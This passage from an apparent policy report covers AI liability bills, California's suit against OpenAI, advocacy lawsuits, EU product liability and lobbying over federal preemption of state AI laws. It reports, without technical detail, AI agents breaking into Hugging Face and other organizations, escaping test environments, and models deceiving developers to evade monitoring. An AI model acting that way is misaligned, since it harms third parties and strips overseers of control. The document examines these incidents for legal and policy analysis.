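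*Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026), a Washington Examiner column, argues that the biggest obstacle to safer cars is an industry that profits when people get hurt. The argument has some merit, since fewer crashes would certainly mean fewer clients for trial lawyers. Waymo's own 2025 study, which covered 56.7 million miles, found about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. If those figures hold up elsewhere, delaying the cars would mean more deaths.

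The lawyers reply that somebody has to protect consumers when regulators don't. Lipsen calls trial lawyers "the last and best defense" and accuses corporations of trying to escape accountability.

The lawyers' incentives are more mixed than Carney suggests. Many drivers carry only $25,000 or $50,000 of insurance for an injury they cause, while the company behind a driverless car can pay millions. A lawyer might prefer a few crashes with a rich defendant to many with poor ones. That preference explains the association's objection to forced arbitration better than a wish to keep driverless cars off the road does. The Teamsters have a simpler interest, because driverless trucks threaten drivers' jobs however safe the trucks are.

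### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

Congress has at least three proposals that would help people harmed by agents. None has become law.

| | Who would be liable | For what | Who could sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI LEAD Act** | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system | Poor design, missing warnings, broken promises and dangerous defects | Federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals | Introduced in September 2025 |
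| **Hawley–Murphy bill** | Developers and users | Reckless design or deployment of agents that hack | Civil plaintiffs, with criminal charges also possible | Announced in September 2026 |
| **CLAIM Act** | Developers | Harm caused by their agents | Third parties | Draft released in October 2026 |

The most detailed proposal is the *AI LEAD Act* by Senators Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican. It would treat AI systems as products and remove many of the current obstacles to a claim. Harm would include financial injury. A developer would be strictly liable for a dangerous defect, even if it had taken all possible care and had no contract with the victim. Contracts could not unreasonably limit a developer's liability to deployers or consumers. The law firm Leake Andersson points out in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that a court could sometimes infer a defect from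 the kind of accident that occurred, without proof of exactly what went wrong.

The act would apply poorly to the summer's break-ins. Its list of who may sue leaves out companies, although the act defines a "claimant" as any person, including a corporation. The omission may be a drafting mistake. The strict liability rule also requires a defect at the time of "sale or distribution", and OpenAI had not released some of the models that attacked Hugging Face, so a court might decide that the rule did not cover them.

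Durbin and Hawley stress in their summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, that the bill prescribes no particular safety steps. The endorsers they list include AAJ, several parents' groups and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that represents families suing technology companies. This combination of grieving parents and lawyers with an interest in future cases resembles the coalitions Yandle described.

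The other two proposals target agents more directly. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, Hawley argued that the makers of a reckless product should be held responsible for the damage if it shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley planned a bill, sponsored with the Democrat Chris Murphy, to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to companies and users that deploy an agent to commit crimes. Most of the other Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China. By the next day, Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) described the bill as introduced.

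Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties most. It would make it easier for them to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Under the draft, a developer could be liable even if it had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The victim would not have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, which is often the most expensive part of a case.

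The Trump administration has given the supporters of such bills a useful argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who prefers existing liability law to new rules, told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". But existing law has gaps. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted by Stanciuc, warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no one would be legally responsible.

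### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Lawyers working for a share of damages did not bring this suit or the other best-known lawsuits over agents. California elects its attorney general, so Bonta stands to gain public approval rather than a fee, which makes him closer to Wilson's policy entrepreneur than to an injury lawyer.

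The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers a community. It claims that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper monitoring, and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing but has refused to give investigators the details.

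California is suing to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and the safeguards it has strengthened since.

Civil penalties under California's unfair competition law are at most $2,500 per violation. Eighty losses of control would cost OpenAI $200,000 if a court counted each one as a single violation. But courts can count misleading statements as separate violations, and in 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh. The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. Local governments in California used one against makers of lead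 paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021.

Private lawyers worked for a contingency fee on the lead paint case. California's courts allow this as long as government lawyers stay in control, so private lawyers can earn fees from public suits. The complaint against OpenAI, however, lists only state employees as counsel.

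If California wins, the court order could protect companies that have no contract with OpenAI and do not know they are at risk. It would also be closer to oversight than damages would be, because it could require better-sealed tests and constant monitoring. At least eight other states have sued OpenAI, but their cases concern what ChatGPT told its users.

### Campaign groups in court

Public Citizen, a consumer group that Nader founded in 1971, and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on November 12. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups want a court to stop the companies from developing or deploying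 new models.

Private groups can't collect damages under this law, and they can sue only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. The argument has promise because in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer partly because its staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. But a judge seems unlikely to use a general business law to halt research at five of the country's largest AI developers.

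Their lawyers include two private firms, one of them led by Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. There are no damages, so the firms can't take a third of an award. California courts can order a losing defendant to pay the other side's lawyers in some public-interest cases, but a firm that mainly wanted money would have chosen a different case.

Another of the groups' lawyers comes from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that had already brought its own case against OpenAI. The nonprofit argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*) and wants a court to stop those agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the case has no merit.

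### Why the hacked companies have stayed out of court

No company that the agents broke into is known to have sued. Hugging Face had the clearest claim, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose to negotiate in public. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that he wanted $100 million of computing power and a complete record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither as of July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

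Suing would have been difficult. The main federal hacking law lets victims sue, but it requires an intentional break-in, and OpenAI can say that nobody there intended one. Damages might also be small, since the incidents caused little reported harm. Hugging Face benefits from good relations with AI developers, and the organizations that Claude entered may not want to tell their customers about the breach. Some of these companies could still sue, because victims generally have two years to do so under the hacking law.

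Delangue's second demand would have helped outsiders more than an ordinary damages award. A full record of the attack could show other companies how to defend themselves, whereas a settlement often keeps the evidence secret.

### What Europe's new law leaves out

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. American courts are still arguing about whether software counts as one. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for national parliaments to write it into law.

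A victim must still prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm, provided the victim shows that this is likely. Companies can't use a contract to escape this liability.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them, but a company can't claim for deleted customer records. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as $600 an agent spends on a useless flight, and violations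 of privacy that cause no other harm.

Companies can still sue under contracts or national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Many European countries also restrict contingency fees, so the pressure to enforce the new rules will come mostly from consumer organizations, which can bring joint actions for the people they represent.

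### Safeguards or the right to sue

AAJ supports some safeguards, but most of its work on AI defends the right to sue. In the test for when a group pushes for oversight, L is normally the loss the group would avoid. Trial lawyers avoid no loss when an agent becomes safer, so AAJ's L is mainly the future fees that a change in the law would protect. AAJ therefore has little reason to campaign for a rule that prevents accidents but doesn't help anyone bring a case.

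ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a policy that would separate the two aims by giving developers immunity from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and disclose more about their systems. AAJ would probably oppose this, since it has spent much of the current Congress fighting immunity for pesticide makers. Its opposition could reflect more than an interest in fees, because immunity would leave victims with nothing if the audits failed.

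The evidence on whether the threat of lawsuits makes products safer is mixed. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that regulators and a company's reputation already encourage safety for many widely sold products. They also estimated that legal and administrative costs come to about a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. Their argument about safety is weaker for AI agents, because neither regulators nor reputation yet does much to protect third parties.

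Research on small aircraft is consistent with Polinsky and Shavell's argument. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that the probability of an accident then fell by about 14 percent, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. A deployer might restrict an agent's permissions more carefully if it could not blame the developer. But most deployers can't inspect a model the way an owner can inspect an old plane, and outsiders can't take precautions against an agent they have never heard of.

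Medicine provides evidence on the other side. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five American states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, and found that preventable hospital errors increased afterwards. Lawsuits also helped anesthesiologists learn why patients were dying. In the mid-1980s, when anesthesiologists faced high insurance premiums, their professional society began studying closed malpractice claims, using files that insurers opened to it. Many patients had died because nobody noticed in time that they were not getting enough oxygen, and better monitoring could have saved them. The society adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and both deaths and premiums fell, although better drugs and equipment also contributed.

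## The lobbying fight over a single federal AI law

California's rules on AI firing decisions and its suit against OpenAI both rest on state law. Congress can override state laws with a federal law, which is called preemption, and technology companies have been asking it to do so for AI since 2025. Their campaign has pushed many groups to take sides in public, so it gives direct evidence of which groups work to influence AI rules.

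### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill by a single vote. One clause would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that help companies deploy AI, and general laws that treat AI the same way as other technology with "comparable functions".

Opponents argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* that the second exception would have saved very little, because AI usually replaces a person, not a similar machine. On their reading, even a family suing over a death caused by AI could have lost, though a court might have interpreted the exception more generously.

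Technology trade groups and the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers across industries, supported the ban. AI developers were divided. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state rules, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban. He thought ten years was far too long for a technology that changes so quickly, and wanted a federal transparency standard instead.

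Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the clause, as did child-safety and youth groups, including Common Sense Media and Fairplay. Lipsen (2025) reports in *The House version of the “big, beautiful bill” would block consumer protections* that more than 250 state lawmakers of both parties also sent a letter, and that the trial lawyers' association, AAJ, was working to remove the clause, which threatened its members' lawsuits.

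Senators tried to shorten the ban to five years, but the compromise failed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The margin overstates opposition to the ban, because even Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had failed.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again that autumn by adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Thirty-six attorneys general objected, and Republican leaders dropped the idea in December. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The article also cites a Forbes report on a $150 million lobbying war over state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a leading group on the states' side, gets its money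 from donors concerned about AI safety and expects states to act faster than Congress.

On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law, so the order created a team at the Justice Department to challenge them in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. Technology investors welcomed the order, while governors and attorneys general from both parties criticized it. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law, but told them to leave state child-safety laws alone, which suggests that child-safety groups had become influential.

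### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House released a 269-page draft bill that offered concessions to defenders of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would, for three years, block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws, such as those on negligence, would remain in force.

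In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. An independent auditor would check each large developer every six months, and fines could reach $1 million a day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that most of these duties, apart from the licensing of auditors, closely follow laws in California and New York and a bill then awaiting signature in Illinois. Developers would therefore benefit mainly from a single federal rule and three years without new state rules.

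The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, praised the draft. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that an affiliated nonprofit had just flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives from companies including Google and Nvidia. The aides returned four days before the draft came out. The trip shows that the industry had access, but the sponsors had probably written most of the 269-page text by then. ITI's members had also lobbied for voluntary safety standards, whereas the draft made audits compulsory.

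House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). ARI was already running advertisements against preemption in the home state of Lori Trahan, one of the Democratic sponsors. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some industry groups also opposed it.

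Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a joint letter with more than 130 signatories, has the longest list of opponents. The signatories argue that developers would challenge almost any state AI law as a rule about "development", and that a state attorney general with a small budget might give up before the case began. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) took a middle position, calling the draft the best federal attempt so far but wanting narrower preemption and stronger federal powers before Congress passed it.

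The draft also included measures on subjects such as fraud, job training and data centers, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes. In July its sponsors introduced the part on large developers separately, as the FRONTIER Act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that a package of online protections for children, including rules for chatbots, moved faster, passing the House on June 29.

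### Which groups stayed away

The table compares the positions that groups took in public on the two main proposals.

| Group | Ten-year ban, 2025 | Great American AI Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology trade groups** | For | ITI praised it, but some industry groups objected |
| **Large employers outside technology** | For, through the US Chamber of Commerce | None signed the joint letter |
| **State officials** | Against | A few state legislators signed the letter |
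| **Unions** | Against | Against, including the service employees, teachers and communications workers |
| **Child-safety groups** | Against | Against |
| **AI safety groups** | Against | Against the preemption, though some liked other parts |
| **Trial lawyers** | Against | AAJ did not sign the letter |
| **Insurers and card networks** | No prominent role | None signed the letter |

A missing signature is weak evidence, since consumer groups and unions dominated the letter and an insurer would more likely lobby privately. But the absences make sense. The ten-year ban would have freed employers from state rules on automated decisions. The 2026 draft left those rules in place, so it offered employers much less. The draft also preserved most of the lawsuits that AAJ wanted to protect. Under either proposal, insurers could keep excluding AI losses and card networks could keep writing their own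 rules.

Lobbying disclosures don't show how much a company spent on AI, because the company reports its total spending each quarter and the subjects it lobbied on without dividing the money among them. Meta, for instance, reported about $24 million of federal lobbying in 2024, but that total also covered subjects such as privacy and competition.

### The 2026 elections

Campaign spending is easier to trace. Much of it went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

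The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

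The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the state's law on advanced AI models and ran for Congress. Sledge's analysis of election filings found that they spent $21.3 million on his Democratic primary, 42 percent of their total primary spending. Stan's figures imply about $23 million, nearly two-thirds of it from Public First in support of Bores. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters opposed AI rules.

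After that the networks became more cautious. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent most of its other general election money on safe seats, where a donation can win goodwill but is unlikely to change the result. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes the same strategy among cryptocurrency companies and finds that most of the money the two industries spent on competitive races backed losers. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

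Voters seemed to care more about data centers than about AI models. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Voters rejected the centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In October, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had already conceded that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep multiplying but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. President Trump can still veto a bill. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act by early January, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

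### Capture, or a reasonable wish for one rule

Opponents of preemption accuse the developers of trying to capture regulation. The joint letter calls the ban on state AI laws the heart of the June draft and the rest "wrapping". Supporters of preemption have made the same accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would help it and hurt startups.

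Developers answer that different rules in every state would be expensive and would slow them down in competition with Chinese rivals. A company can't easily train a separate model for each state. Carmakers made a similar complaint about emissions rules in the 1960s. The joint letter's signatories reply that states deliberately made their few laws on AI developers similar. States passed more than 100 AI laws in 2025, but many covered other matters, such as deepfakes and hiring. The developers' argument is therefore stronger when applied to future state laws than to existing ones.

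Sacks's version of the charge does not fit the federal bills well. Stigler's railroads got limits that burdened their rivals, but the strictest duties in the June draft would fall on the largest developers. The other version, that developers accept familiar duties to avoid tougher ones, is more plausible. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. But legislators may also copy existing practice because they know companies can follow it.

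Developers have also made voluntary commitments without waiting for Congress. Leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord could bring audits sooner than a law would, but outsiders who are harmed cannot enforce it.

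### Who gives regulators evidence

Some researchers worry about a subtler form of capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this by examining the sources that people cite when federal agencies ask for comments on AI.

The researchers chose 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. These had drawn 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after they removed duplicates, supplementary files and anything shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against documents they had labeled by hand. They then compared commenters while holding comment length constant.

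Businesses, the largest group, cited the least evidence of any kind of organization. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. Comments of the same length from universities had 2.4 times as many, those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and those from trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

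Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work either. Of the 38 commenters who made 55 percent of these self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory of capture through information.

The study can't rule out capture by other routes. A company that meets officials privately may influence them without being cited in a footnote, and the researchers note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. They also didn't measure whether citations changed any rule. They cite a separate study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The business category combines AI developers with every other kind of company, so the results don't show whether insurers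 or banks took part. Most of the comments the researchers removed for being too short came from individuals.

### How much of the fight was about agents

Very little of this effort was directly about agents. The ten-year ban would have affected them because it covered automated decision systems, and it would probably have stopped California from enforcing its later law on AI firing decisions. But the examples in the Senate brief included chatbots, medical errors, voice scams and rent-setting software, and the closest to an agent was the driverless car.

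The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the June draft mentions agents once, in describing a voluntary testing program that also covers models and robots. The draft's duties on large developers would cover some agents indirectly. Developers would have to plan for models that evade oversight during internal use, which is relevant to the break-ins of summer 2026. But the draft doesn't make a model's deceiving its developer to escape monitoring a reportable incident, as the state laws do. Most accidents would also fall far below the draft's threshold for a catastrophe. An agent that destroyed $3 million of a company's records would cause less than a third of one percent of the damage required.

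The joint letter does not mention agents either. Its signatories write about children, deepfakes, weapons, biased hiring and artists' voices. They also argue that the only way to stop a model from doing something dangerous is to change its training, so any rule on behavior becomes a rule on development. That is less true of agents, since the company using one can restrict its permissions or block its requests from outside the model. Under the June draft, a state could probably still require those limits, but it probably could not require developers to seal off their tests.

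Bills in Congress have had a similar focus. The consumer-protection section of Steptoe's August 2026 tracker lists 27 AI bills, more than half of them about faked images, voices or likenesses. Several others deal with copyright or patients. None of the 27 is about agents that act for their users. The list is a selection, however, and Congress has separate proposals on agents, including the AI Kill Switch Act and the bills on developers' liability.

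The break-ins gave supporters of a federal law a new argument. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. At the time, the Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. But the bill covers only developers of the most advanced models, not businesses that use agents.
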